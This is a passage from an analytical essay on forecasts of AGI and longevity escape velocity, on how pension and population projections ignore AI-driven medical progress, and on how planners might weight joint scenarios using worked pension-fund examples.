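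The way a question is asked can still change the answers by a large factor. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

### When medicine will defeat aging

The earliest forecast dates for defeating aging come from individuals. Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) reports that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity, when life expectancy rises faster than people age, around 2032. Kurzweil argues that drug discovery is starting to improve as computing did, because AI can search millions of molecules and simulate biological processes that researchers used to study through slow experiments. In November, 24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя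 зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026) gave Kurzweil's date as 2029. The article also gives his estimate that research already gives people back about four months for every year they live, and reports that Olshansky disagrees with the forecast.

Four months a year is about twice the rate implied by falling old-age death rates in Western Europe. More importantly, a large mortality trial takes about eight years, so one that began today would finish around 2034. For Kurzweil to be right about 2032, treatments already in trials would have to work extremely well, or millions of people would have to take new ones before anyone had shown that they prolong life.

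OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made vaguer predictions. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), he expected "real significant strides" in biology, health and curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, and said death could become a choice. The first prediction covers the period to May 2028 but would be hard to prove wrong, because a good phase 3 result for rentosertib or an approval of zasocitinib would arguably count as a stride. The second has no date. TechSpot also reports that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis advises people to avoid dying "from something stupid" before 2030, and that Elon Musk considers semi-immortality a very solvable problem because the whole body ages together.

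Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, asks whether people now in middle age could be the last generation to die. If the Metaculus median of 2054 is right, a woman who is 50 today will probably live to see a country reach escape velocity, since she would be 78 that year and has a remaining life expectancy of about 32 years. "Already cured" still overstates the case, because she can't buy the treatment yet and her country may not be the first to have it. *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a collection of forecasts for the next hundred years, predicts that the gains by 2122 will be largest in the G7 countries.

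Researchers on aging disagree about the near future, as well as about what aging is. In 2022, Gladyshev and colleagues asked 103 people whether average lifespan in developed countries would rise by at least ten years within 20 years. Slightly more agreed than disagreed, with 28 disagreeing and two strongly disagreeing. Such a rise would be half the pace of escape velocity, but about twice the pace at which record life expectancy has risen since 1840. Professors were more likely than students and postdoctoral researchers to reject the statement. They may know more about why earlier hopes failed, or they may just be less open to new ideas.

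On Metaculus, optimism about aging seems to depend on optimism about AI. In September 2025, Metaculus' *By 1 January 2067, will any medical interventions for healthy adults extend* (2020) gave a 58% chance of treatments that add at least 25 years to average lifespans. The middle half of the forecasts in June ran from 33% to 78%. That year, the forecast chance that an FDA-approved treatment would reverse biological age by ten years before 2032 fell from 22% in February to 17% in September, while the forecast for life extension after AGI rose. Although only 17 people had answered the 2032 question, these changes are what one would expect if forecasters had become more hopeful about future AI but not about the treatments now in trials.

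The expert panel has forecast how much AI will contribute to medicine, but not when aging will end. In 2025 the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 25% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts said at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter said at most 10%. The public's median was 15%. The superforecasters' median was 45%, and this was the only subject on which they expected more from AI than the experts did.

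Both median forecasts would be hard to meet. Clinical development takes about ten years, so most drugs approved around 2040 will enter trials around 2030. AI-discovered drugs now make up only about 1% of those in development. Their share would have to rise 25-fold in a few years, unless they sold much better than other drugs or companies used the label "AI-discovered" more loosely. Even if the forecasts were met, hardly any of these sales would have to come from drugs that slow aging.

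### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

The best record of past forecasts comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models, and to an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

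| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An event with a probability of 9.7% can still happen, and the same improvements in language models probably drove all four outcomes, so it's better to count them as one or two surprises than as four. But the panel's more recent forecasts also look too cautious. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*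 (2026) reports.

The panel's eighth wave already shows signs of the same error. Experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, November's 50% horizon of 27 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. It would then reach eight hours in two to four months, depending on whether the recent or the older trend holds. The median expert had expected eight hours by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028.

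The most optimistic forecasters have made the opposite error. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a path to superintelligence in 2027, the year the group considered most likely, although their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% after later data came in. If progress fell short of the group's latest forecast by the same proportion, an event expected at the end of 2027 would happen between May and August 2028, a delay that would matter a great deal to an AI company but very little to a pension fund.

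The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes, but a date that moves by more than a year in one quarter probably shouldn't determine a 30-year plan.

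In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The medians of many people's forecasts were much more accurate, but even they didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because the questions covered only two or three years and many concerned rare events that didn't happen. If current trends continue, AI will reach a time horizon of one working year between 2028 and 2030, and longevity escape velocity will never arrive. Forecasters who expect escape velocity are predicting a break in the trend, which these short-run results can't rule out.

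### Earlier predictions about aging

There is no comparable tournament for aging, so the record consists mainly of predictions by well-known optimists. In 2004 de Grey wrote for the BBC that all parts of his plan for repairing the damage of aging should be working in mice within ten years, and perhaps in humans ten years after that. By 2014 the most reliable drug in mice was rapamycin, which was not part of his plan. By 2024 no treatment had been shown to slow aging in people. De Grey could fairly reply that he never got the funding he had asked for. *Longevity escape velocity* quotes his later estimate of a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

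The same article reports that Kurzweil said in 2018 that escape velocity was 10 to 12 years away, or between 2028 and 2030. His dates have stayed within a few years of 2030, so it is too early to call them wrong. But if he were right, we would expect life expectancy to be rising much faster by now, and in Japan it rose by only about a fifth of a year in 2025. He has done far better on AI, where his 1999 prediction of human-level AI by 2029 seemed absurdly early to most experts and is now close to the Metaculus median. His method extends exponential trends in computing, which suits AI much better than it suits trials that must run until participants die.

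Demographers who predicted a ceiling on life expectancy were also often wrong, so the optimists' failures don't prove the pessimists right. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad, an optimist, bet Olshansky, a pessimist, that someone alive that year would still be alive and of sound mind at 150 in the year 2150. Each staked $150, to be paid to the winner's heirs, and they doubled the stakes in 2016.

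Austad's heirs need only one survivor to win the bet, but under today's medicine there would almost certainly be none. If Metaculus users are right, the heirs should win easily. A woman born in 2000 will be 54 in 2054. If she lives in a country at escape velocity, her yearly risk of death could stay at about 0.45% for the next 96 years, which would give her about a 65% chance of reaching 150. The bet is therefore a good test of whether a new kind of medicine will arrive this century, but its outcome won't show when it arrives.

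### Who gains from which answer

Executives of AI companies benefit when people expect both AGI and cures soon, because the prospect of AGI attracts investors and staff, and the prospect of cures makes the public more patient with the risks. TechSpot makes this point about Brockman, and it applies to Hassabis and Legg too. Their forecasts still deserve some weight, because they see unreleased models and because Metaculus users, who mostly have no such interest, predict dates that aren't much later.

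The AI Futures Project warns about the dangers of AI, and those warnings are more urgent if AGI is near. But the group has also published updates that pushed its dates back, which it would be unlikely to do if it were interested only in alarm. People who raise money for aging research need treatments to seem close enough to be worth funding, but not so close that they will arrive without funding. Kurzweil is 78 and would need to live only to 84 to benefit from his own prediction. Olshansky has both his reputation and $300 at stake in the forecast he made in 1990.

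These interests suggest giving less weight to an AI executive's prediction that cures will soon follow AGI, since predicting AGI and predicting cures both help the company. They don't show that a forecast is wrong.

### How far to correct today's forecasts

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy in the tournament and their views on long-run risks, so we can't use the accuracy scores to decide whose forecasts for 2050 deserve more weight.

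The same participants who underestimated AI overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, respectively 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Treatments for aging resemble these technologies more than they resemble language models, because they also need physical testing, heavy investment and official approval. Forecasts on two climate questions are weak evidence about medicine, but these errors are consistent with the delays seen in drug trials.

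The panel's 2050 forecast for AGI is probably too late, given how quickly AI progress has overtaken its other forecasts. Moving the date several years earlier seems justified, but not 20 years, because the panel's errors were mostly in forecasts about tests that a computer can grade, whereas its definition of AGI requires doing nearly every kind of desk work. Metaculus users have already moved their median from 2033 to 2030 in 14 months, so correcting their forecast further risks counting the same evidence twice.

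There is less reason to bring the aging dates forward by the same amount. If AGI arrived in October 2033 and did everything except follow-up 100 times as fast, the four successive rounds of trials in the earlier 12-year example would end in early 2054, which is, by coincidence, almost exactly when Metaculus users expected escape velocity. With AGI in April 2030, the four rounds would end in the summer of 2050. If the first round also validated a surrogate endpoint, giving later rounds a reliable way to measure aging, they would end in 2038. That is about 12 years earlier, more than three times the change in the AGI forecast.

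## How long-range plans treat AI and longer lives today

Official planners project death rates mostly from past death rates, and none of the main population projections includes a year in which medicine starts to slow aging. The best-known AI scenarios describe AI progress almost month by month but hardly cover how long people live.

### Population projections

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that global life expectancy will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, or about seven weeks per calendar year. That is less than half the pace since 1995, which has been about 15 weeks per year. The slowdown is reasonable if future gains have to come from older people living longer. The three scenarios that the United Nations added to this edition all concern births to adolescents. UN demographers recommend automation to countries with aging populations as a way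 to raise productivity, but they don't present it as a possible cause of longer lives.

Leaving out treatments for aging affects the UN's best-known projection, that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN's figures imply about 134 million births in 2024. If births continued at that level and halved death rates let each person live seven or eight years longer, the world would eventually have about a billion more people.

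The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) gives more detailed assumptions for Social Security, the US public pension program. Its three scenarios run to 2100 and are named for their effect on the program's finances, so old people live longest in the "high-cost" one. The table compares the scenarios with a good decade in the recent past and with longevity escape velocity. Its last column uses the Gompertz slope of 0.09.

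| | Yearly fall in death rates at 65 and over | Years to halve them | Shift in survival per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost scenario | 0.26% | 267 | 1.5 weeks |
| Best estimate | 0.69% | 100 | 4 weeks |
| High-cost scenario | 1.15% | 60 | 7 weeks |
| United States, 1999–2009 | 1.80% | 39 | 10 weeks |
| Longevity escape velocity | 9% | 8 | 52 weeks |

The trustees think overall costs are very unlikely to be as high as in the high-cost scenario. Yet death rates in that scenario fall more slowly than they did between 1999 and 2009, when better drugs and surgery helped heart and cancer patients. A single decade is a weak guide to the next 75 years, especially since the decline slowed to 0.57% a year between 2009 and 2024. Still, the trustees' range excludes a decline as fast as the one from 1999 to 2009, so it also excludes any faster decline from a drug against aging.

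In *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), the Social Security Administration's actuaries accept that medicine might fundamentally alter aging, but see "no clear evidence that it will be achieved" within 75 years. Their list of 20 factors that will influence death rates includes new drugs, obesity, climate change and how much people value life, but not AI.

The Social Security Administration does discuss AI in a companion paper issued the same day, *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). Its actuaries describe an emerging consensus that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and cite a study projecting that it will raise productivity substantially. They still keep their assumption that productivity will grow 1.63% a year, which they base on long historical trends. They argue that if AI speeds up growth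 for a while, it will help lift growth from its recent slow pace to the average they already assume. The trustees have therefore considered AI's effect on wages, but their mortality assumptions don't reflect any effect of AI on how long people collect a pension.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is slightly more optimistic about longevity. In its *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), life expectancy at birth rises from 79.0 years in 2026 to 82.3 in 2056, and remaining life expectancy at 65 rises from 19.8 years to 21.9. Under the Gompertz formula, the increase at 65 implies that death rates among older people fall by about 0.8% a year. CBO assumes that after 2028 each age group's death rate will fall as fast as it did on average from 1950 to 2019. It cites advances in medical technology as one reason the long run is uncertain. CBO includes AI in its economic forecast, but expects it to raise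 business output by only 1% by 2036, according to NTD's *Social Security Trust Fund Projected to Run Out by 2032, CBO Says*.

For 2056, the trustees project a life expectancy at birth of 81.7 years and the Census Bureau projects 83.8. The three federal forecasts span a range of about two years, less than a third of what halving death rates would add to life expectancy.

The European Union's Solvency II rules make insurers consider larger surprises. The standard longevity test is a sudden, permanent 20% fall in death rates at every age, and the capital requirement as a whole is meant to cover losses expected once in 200 years. The test doesn't depend on the cause, so an insurer can prepare for a drug against aging without a view on AI. But it covers only a single drop of fixed size, while successive treatments would cause several drops.

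### AI scenarios

In *AI 2027*, a fictional AI company goes within one year from automating most of a research engineer's job to having AIs that outdo all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They also estimate AI's share of American electricity in 2026 (2.5%), the company's revenue, and the size of a protest in Washington.

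The story covers medicine in much less detail. The hopeful ending has cures for many diseases arriving in 2029, along with fusion power and a basic income, but it gives no date for a treatment of aging. In the other ending, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. Politics changes enormously in both because of job losses, rivalry with China and the power of whoever controls the AI, but the story includes no debate about the retirement age.

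The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings, to help European policymakers. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In "Big AI", capable agents transform industries including drug discovery. In "Plateau", aging populations and rising health costs strain public budgets, which makes governments reluctant to restrict free AI models that could make services cheaper. Treatments for aging play no part in that decision, although healthier old people would affect a health budget very differently from cheaper care.

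This omission is defensible because the scenarios end around 2029. A trial large enough to show that a drug prolongs life takes about eight years, so even a very capable AI in 2027 would probably leave death rates in 2029 almost unchanged. But combining these scenarios with the official projections doesn't show a planner how AI might change lifespans in later decades. The AI scenarios end before their AI could have much effect on aging, and the official projections continue to 2054 or 2100 without accounting for such AI.

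### Why plans leave one side out

This is partly because planners hold constant whatever lies outside their own field. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI technology and dozens on AI governance, but they don't mention consulting experts on aging. The trustees' actuaries consulted medical researchers and demographers about mortality. For productivity, they consulted economists' work on AI. Each group can study its own subject carefully and still miss an effect of one subject on the other.

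Official forecasters also have to defend their numbers in public, and numbers based on past data are the easiest to defend. *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026), from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, calls this year's mortality and productivity assumptions unpersuasive, although both are close to historical trends. An actuary who assumed that an undiscovered drug would arrive in 2045 would face much harsher criticism. Because longer lives worsen Social Security's projected finances, opponents could also accuse the agency of inventing a crisis.

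The trustees do depart from the data in places. For deaths from heart disease and stroke at 85 and over, specialists surveyed for a 2016 study expected yearly falls of 0.5% to 0.6%, while the trustees assume 1.5%. But they tie their outer scenarios to the middle one, setting long-run rates of improvement at one third of the best estimate in the low-cost scenario and twice the best estimate in the high-cost one. The scenarios are therefore slower and faster versions of the same trend and can't include a break in it, such as a drug that cuts most causes of death at once.

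Other agencies face the same problem. Britain's Office for National Statistics supplements past data with advice from an outside expert panel. Such a panel could warn of a change before it shows up in death rates, but only if a member follows the relevant research.

Scenario writers are freer, but they have to keep the number of scenarios manageable. Two yes-or-no questions give four combinations, and ten give 1,024. Organizing scenarios around two axes keeps the number small, but an issue that isn't on either axis tends to stay the same in every scenario.

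The five European scenarios show that adding more axes doesn't necessarily bring in medicine or aging. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, which give 512 combinations. It then discarded the implausible or irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest. The nine factors include automated AI research, rivalry between the United States and China, and safeguards against misuse, but none concerns medicine or aging.

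Its method would probably have excluded aging even if somebody had proposed it. The team kept only factors that were roughly independent of one another and removed "downstream" ones, such as job losses, that mostly follow from the rest. Progress on aging would be downstream too, since much of it is expected to come from AI. This rule makes sense for choosing what drives a scenario, but a pension fund cares mainly about downstream effects. Two futures with identical AI are very different for a fund if only one includes a working drug against aging.

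### Support theory and the missing row

Psychologists have found another reason why people give too little probability to possibilities that nobody lists. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description can make the same event seem more likely. In their formula, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

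P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is *support*, the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Suppose A is the same event as "A₁ or A₂", and that A₁ and A₂ can't both happen. Then the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the parts of an event can raise its support, and judging each part separately can raise the total further. This is the *unpacking effect*. A perfectly consistent person would give the event the same support whether it was described as a whole, described with its parts spelled out, or judged part by part and added up.

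In one experiment, 120 Stanford students estimated how Americans die. Half of them judged the probability that a person chosen at random from the previous year's deaths had died of each cause on a list. Some lists had a single entry for natural causes, and others divided it into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. No student judged both versions. The average estimates were:

| | One entry | Separate entries, added up | Actual share |
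|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 22% + 18% + 33% = 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 32% + 10% + 11% = 53% | 8% |

The students estimated probabilities separately for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. They gave accidents alone as much probability as others gave all unnatural causes together.

Unpacking made the estimate for natural causes more accurate but the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate, so a longer list isn't always better. The experiment does show that the choice of entries can change an estimate by 15 or 20 percentage points without giving anybody new information.

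The trustees' actuaries use a list of this kind, projecting death rates separately for heart disease and stroke, cancer, violence and accidents, respiratory disease, dementia, and all other causes. For people aged 65 to 84, they assume long-run declines ranging from 1.9% a year for heart disease and stroke to 0.1% for dementia. At 0.1% a year, halving the death rate from dementia would take about 700 years.

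A drug that slowed aging would reduce deaths from several of these causes at once, but it has no row of its own. Cancer and dementia specialists might each reasonably leave it out of their estimates because it isn't really a treatment for either disease. Support theory suggests that the drug would then get too little probability overall. Nobody has tested this on the trustees' actuaries, who may have considered such a drug and rejected it, as their remark about altering aging suggests. A separate row would at least require them to write down a number, even one close to zero.

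The same effect can make AI-driven cures seem too likely. Someone who hears separately about AI-designed drugs, cell reprogramming, simulated trials and replacement organs may give each a modest probability and end up with a total higher than the evidence supports. Detailed stories carry a similar risk. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, which makes their predictions easier to check but may also make them too convincing.

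### Expecting cures at once

Some people make the opposite mistake and plan as if cures will follow AI almost immediately. The forum simulation with an average delay of five years is one example. The 2029 cures in *AI 2027* are less extreme, because an AI far beyond human ability might find several treatments that work quickly enough to show results in a short trial.

People who expect a cure soon may neglect ordinary medicine, which has recently made good progress against some diseases. According to the Social Security Administration, US cancer death rates at ages 65 to 84 fell by about 2.0% a year for men and 1.8% for women between 2014 and 2024, compared with averages of 1.1% and 0.5% since 1979. Most of the improvement probably came from less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, and none of it from AI-discovered drugs.

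Falling death rates matter even to someone who is sure that a cure for aging is coming. Suppose a treatment that stops aging becomes available in exactly 15 years. Under the Gompertz model, a 70-year-old woman with a remaining life expectancy of 16 years has a 54% chance of living to receive it if death rates stay as they are now. If death rates fall by 1.5% a year, as they have among older people in Western Europe, her chance rises to 58%, so four more of every 100 such women would live to receive the treatment. If the cure came late or never, the decline in death rates would still have been worthwhile, but a health ministry that had cut its blood-pressure program to wait for AI would have gained nothing by waiting.

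The cost of treatment also matters. American health spending rose from 5% of the economy in 1960 to 18% in 2024, and the trustees' actuaries expect tighter budgets to slow future gains in survival. Faster discovery wouldn't remove this limit unless the new treatments were cheap. A plan that assumes AGI will lead directly to longer lives for everybody ignores the need to pay for treatments as well as the need to test them in clinical trials.

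### What the omission costs a pension fund

A fund that pays a new 65-year-old retiree $20,000 a year for life, rising with prices, would pay for an average of 19.8 years, based on CBO's figure for remaining life expectancy at that age. If death rates halved at every age, the retiree's remaining life expectancy would match that of someone who is about 57 today. That is 26.0 years on a Gompertz curve fitted to CBO's figure, so the fund would have to pay for about six more years.

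The cost rises by a smaller percentage than the number of payments, because the fund can invest the money for later payments until they are due. The table uses a return of 2.3% a year above inflation, the Social Security Administration's long-run assumption for the bonds in its trust funds. Each row assumes that death rates change on the day the person retires.

| Death rates after retirement | Expected years of payment | Money needed at 65 |
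|---|---|---|
| As today | 19.8 | $306,000 |
| 20% lower (the European insurance test) | 21.7 | $329,000 |
| Half as high | 26.0 | $377,000 |
| A quarter as high | 32.7 | $445,000 |
| Yearly risk stays at its level at 65 (escape velocity) | 82 | $574,000 |

Halving death rates raises the cost by 23%. A fund with $306 million, exactly enough for 1,000 new retirees, would then have only 81% of what it needed. An insurer that had prepared for the European test would have covered about a third of the increase.

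At escape velocity, the expected number of payments quadruples but the cost less than doubles, because a pension fund needs to set aside only about $4,000 today for a payment due in 70 years. Even a retiree who never died would cost about $880,000, a little less than three times as much as now. Escape velocity would be very expensive for the fund, but the cost would be finite as long as its investments kept earning more than inflation.

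A sudden halving of death rates is the worst case, since new treatments would reach people over many years. If the halving took 20 years, the retiree could expect about 24.2 years of payments instead of 26.0. The fund has probably allowed for some improvement. With the trustees' best estimate of 0.69% a year, the same retiree would get about 20.7 years, so the omission would amount to three and a half years instead of six. *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026) gives official American figures both with and without future improvements. A fund that used the figures without them would underestimate its costs even if medicine only continued its present course.

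A public pension funded by today's workers also depends on how many workers there are. CBO expects the United States to have 2.2 people aged 25 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over in 2056, down from 2.7 now. If death rates were half as high as CBO projects, the ratio would eventually drop to about 1.7. Raising the retirement age from 65 to nearly 73 would bring the expected years of payment back to today's level. Whether that would be fair depends on health, because a treatment that postponed death without postponing disability would leave many 70-year-olds unable to work.

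AI could also make the fund's investments more profitable. If the return above inflation rose from 2.3% to about 4.1%, the fund could cover the cost of halved death rates without extra money. A fund that models longer lives but ignores AI's effect on the economy could therefore overestimate its losses. But cheap drugs could halve death rates while returns stayed the same, and a fund that had counted on higher returns would then discover the shortfall when its members were already in their eighties.

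## How to set the weights

Anyone planning for both AI and aging has to divide attention among several possible futures. The obvious first step is to estimate how likely each one is, but many professional scenario writers refuse to do that.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Herman Kahn introduced scenarios as a planning tool at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, when he described different paths to nuclear war to the US Air Force. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes how two companies adapted the idea. Ian Wilson's team at General Electric assigned probabilities to four possible futures for the American consumer market, while Pierre Wack's team at Shell described two futures for oil without assigning any. Shell's approach became the standard, and Wilson later adopted it. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Wack and his colleague Ted Newland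 wanted scenarios to be plausible above all. Shell still says its scenarios don't describe what will happen, "or even what will probably happen".

Wack thought managers relied too heavily on statistical forecasts, and a scenario with a probability looks like another forecast. Managers may then prepare for the most likely scenario and forget the others, although an unlikely one may be the most dangerous. The probability also looks more precise than it is. Millett, writing in the same tradition, adds a practical objection: teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on its probability. These objections apply to a drug that slows aging, because there are no past cases from which to calculate how often such drugs appear.

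Millett nevertheless prefers to use probabilities where an organization is comfortable with them. He has run more than 100 scenario projects, and found that planners who say they treat all scenarios equally usually don't. They come to favor the ones they find most interesting, which are often the ones they want to come true. Writing down a probability forces them to explain their judgment. Millett's company sold this kind of analysis, but it is hard to deny that planners weight scenarios implicitly. A pension fund that spends nothing on preparing for longer lives has given that scenario a weight of zero, even if its board never discussed probabilities.

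Experimental evidence also suggests that people still think about probability when asked what is plausible. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked three groups for extreme values of outcomes such as British coronavirus deaths. One group had to name values that were still "probable", another values that were still "plausible", and the third "surprising" values. The first two groups gave similar answers, while the third gave more extreme ones. A team that wants to take longevity escape velocity seriously should therefore probably ask what would surprise it, then estimate probabilities separately.

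Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose combining the two methods in much this way. They argue that scenarios are too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow, as Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports. Planners would first imagine a range of futures, then use regular forecasts to track which of them is becoming more likely. Their follow-up, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021), responds to several commentators who doubted that this works when the uncertainty is too deep to quantify. Tetlock himself acknowledges part of the problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which says that forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. Forecasting progress on aging has the same two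 problems.

*Robust decision making*, a method developed largely at RAND, lets planners start without agreeing on probabilities. They test each plan in many scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for a plan that does tolerably well in every scenario. For example, the pension fund described earlier has $306 million for 1,000 new retirees and would need $377 million if death rates halved. If it could insure itself against longer lives for a hypothetical $15 million, it would lose that amount whether or not death rates halved. Without insurance, it would lose nothing if death rates stayed as expected and $71 million if they halved, so insurance is the robust choice.

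The board can then calculate how likely the halving would have to be for the insurance to pay for itself on average, which is 15/71, or about 21%. Members who put the chance at 30% and 60% can stop arguing, because both should buy. Members who put it at 10% and 30% still disagree, so the method has only postponed their dispute. The result also depends heavily on which scenarios the board lists. If it adds one in which markets crash and the fund badly needs the $15 million, insurance may no longer look robust. Choosing the list therefore involves some of the same judgments as assigning probabilities, but makes them less openly.

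### A joint table

Joint probabilities are the most useful, because progress on aging depends on AI. The numbers that follow are invented and only illustrate the method. AI counts as fast if AGI arrives by 2035, and progress on aging counts as fast if death rates after 65 are half of today's by 2050. At the recent Western European pace of decline, 1.5% a year, death rates would be about 30% lower by 2050. Halving them would require a decline of about 2.9% a year, which is fast by historical standards but far short of escape velocity.

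Suppose AI progress has a 50% chance of being fast, and progress on aging has a 40% chance of being fast if AI is fast but only a 5% chance if AI is slow. Each joint probability is the probability of an AI speed times the probability of an aging speed given that AI speed, so the chance that both are fast is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

| | Probability | If wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, fast aging progress | 20% | 11.25% |
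| Fast AI, slow aging progress | 30% | 38.75% |
| Slow AI, fast aging progress | 2.5% | 11.25% |
| Slow AI, slow aging progress | 47.5% | 38.75% |

The last column shows the result of multiplying one team's estimates for AI by another team's estimates for aging. Both teams can be right, since the overall chance of fast progress on aging is 22.5% in either column. But multiplying their estimates lowers the chance that both are fast from 20% to about 11%, and makes the chance of a medical breakthrough without fast AI four and a half times too high. In the correct column, about 89% of the futures with fast progress on aging (20 out of 22.5) also have fast AI, so planners preparing for much longer lives should usually assume that AI has also changed the world in other ways.

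This conclusion depends on the inputs:

| Fast AI | Fast aging progress if AI is fast | Fast aging progress if AI is slow | Both fast | Both fast if treated as independent | Share of fast-aging futures with fast AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5% | 20% | 11% | 89% |
| 80% | 40% | 5% | 32% | 26% | 97% |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 8% | 2.4% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 3.8% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 67% |
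| 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

The last column comes from multiplying the odds of fast AI by how many times more likely fast progress on aging is with fast AI than without it. In the first row, the odds are 1 to 1 and the multiplier is 8 (40% divided by 5%), which gives 8 to 1, or 89%. Someone who thinks AI will do little for medicine might choose the fourth row, where the multiplier is only 2. Treating fast AI and fast progress on aging as independent is correct only in the last row, where AI makes no difference. The error from assuming independence is proportionally largest when fast AI is unlikely. In the third row, this assumption lowers the estimated chance that both are fast by 70%.

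Disagreements about medicine affect the overall chance of fast progress on aging about as much as disagreements about AI. Raising the chance of fast AI from 20% to 80% raises that overall chance from 12% to 33%. Keeping fast AI at 50% and raising the chance of fast progress on aging given fast AI from 10% to 65% raises it from 7.5% to 35%. The 65% happens to match the Metaculus forecast for radical life extension within five years of AGI, but that forecast is for a different event, so a planner can't simply copy it into this table.

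### From probability to weight

A scenario's weight also depends on the stakes, on what the planner can change, and on how soon the planner has to decide. One can combine these in a simple formula:

weight of a scenario = (its probability × the benefit of preparing for it now) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all scenarios)

The benefit of preparing now is the loss a planner avoids by acting today instead of waiting. It can be zero even when the stakes are enormous. A pension fund can do nothing for its members in a future where AI kills everyone, so it should ignore that future when it sets its reserves. The benefit is also small when waiting does little harm. A health ministry doesn't have to decide today who will get a drug that nobody has invented. But if it wants more hospitals to run large trials in 2032, it has to start training staff years before.

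Fast AI might raise the pension fund's investment returns, which would pay for some of the extra pensions. If the higher returns cover half the shortfall on average, the fund loses $35.5 million when AI and progress on aging are both fast, and the full $71 million when only progress on aging is. The expected shortfall is then 20% × 35.5 + 2.5% × 71, or about $8.9 million. The future in which only progress on aging is fast accounts for 11% of the probability of fast progress on aging but 20% of the expected shortfall, because the fund has no extra returns from AI to offset the cost of longer lives.

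This changes the insurance decision. The 22.5% chance of halved death rates is just above the 21% at which the insurance pays for itself, so a board that considered only mortality would buy it. A board that included AI's effect on returns would find an expected shortfall well below the $15 million price. It might still buy the insurance, since an insurer can absorb a $71 million loss more easily than a small fund can. If it wrongly treated AI and aging as independent, it would estimate the expected shortfall at $12 million, which is 35% too high, and attribute two thirds of it to what is actually the least likely of the four futures.

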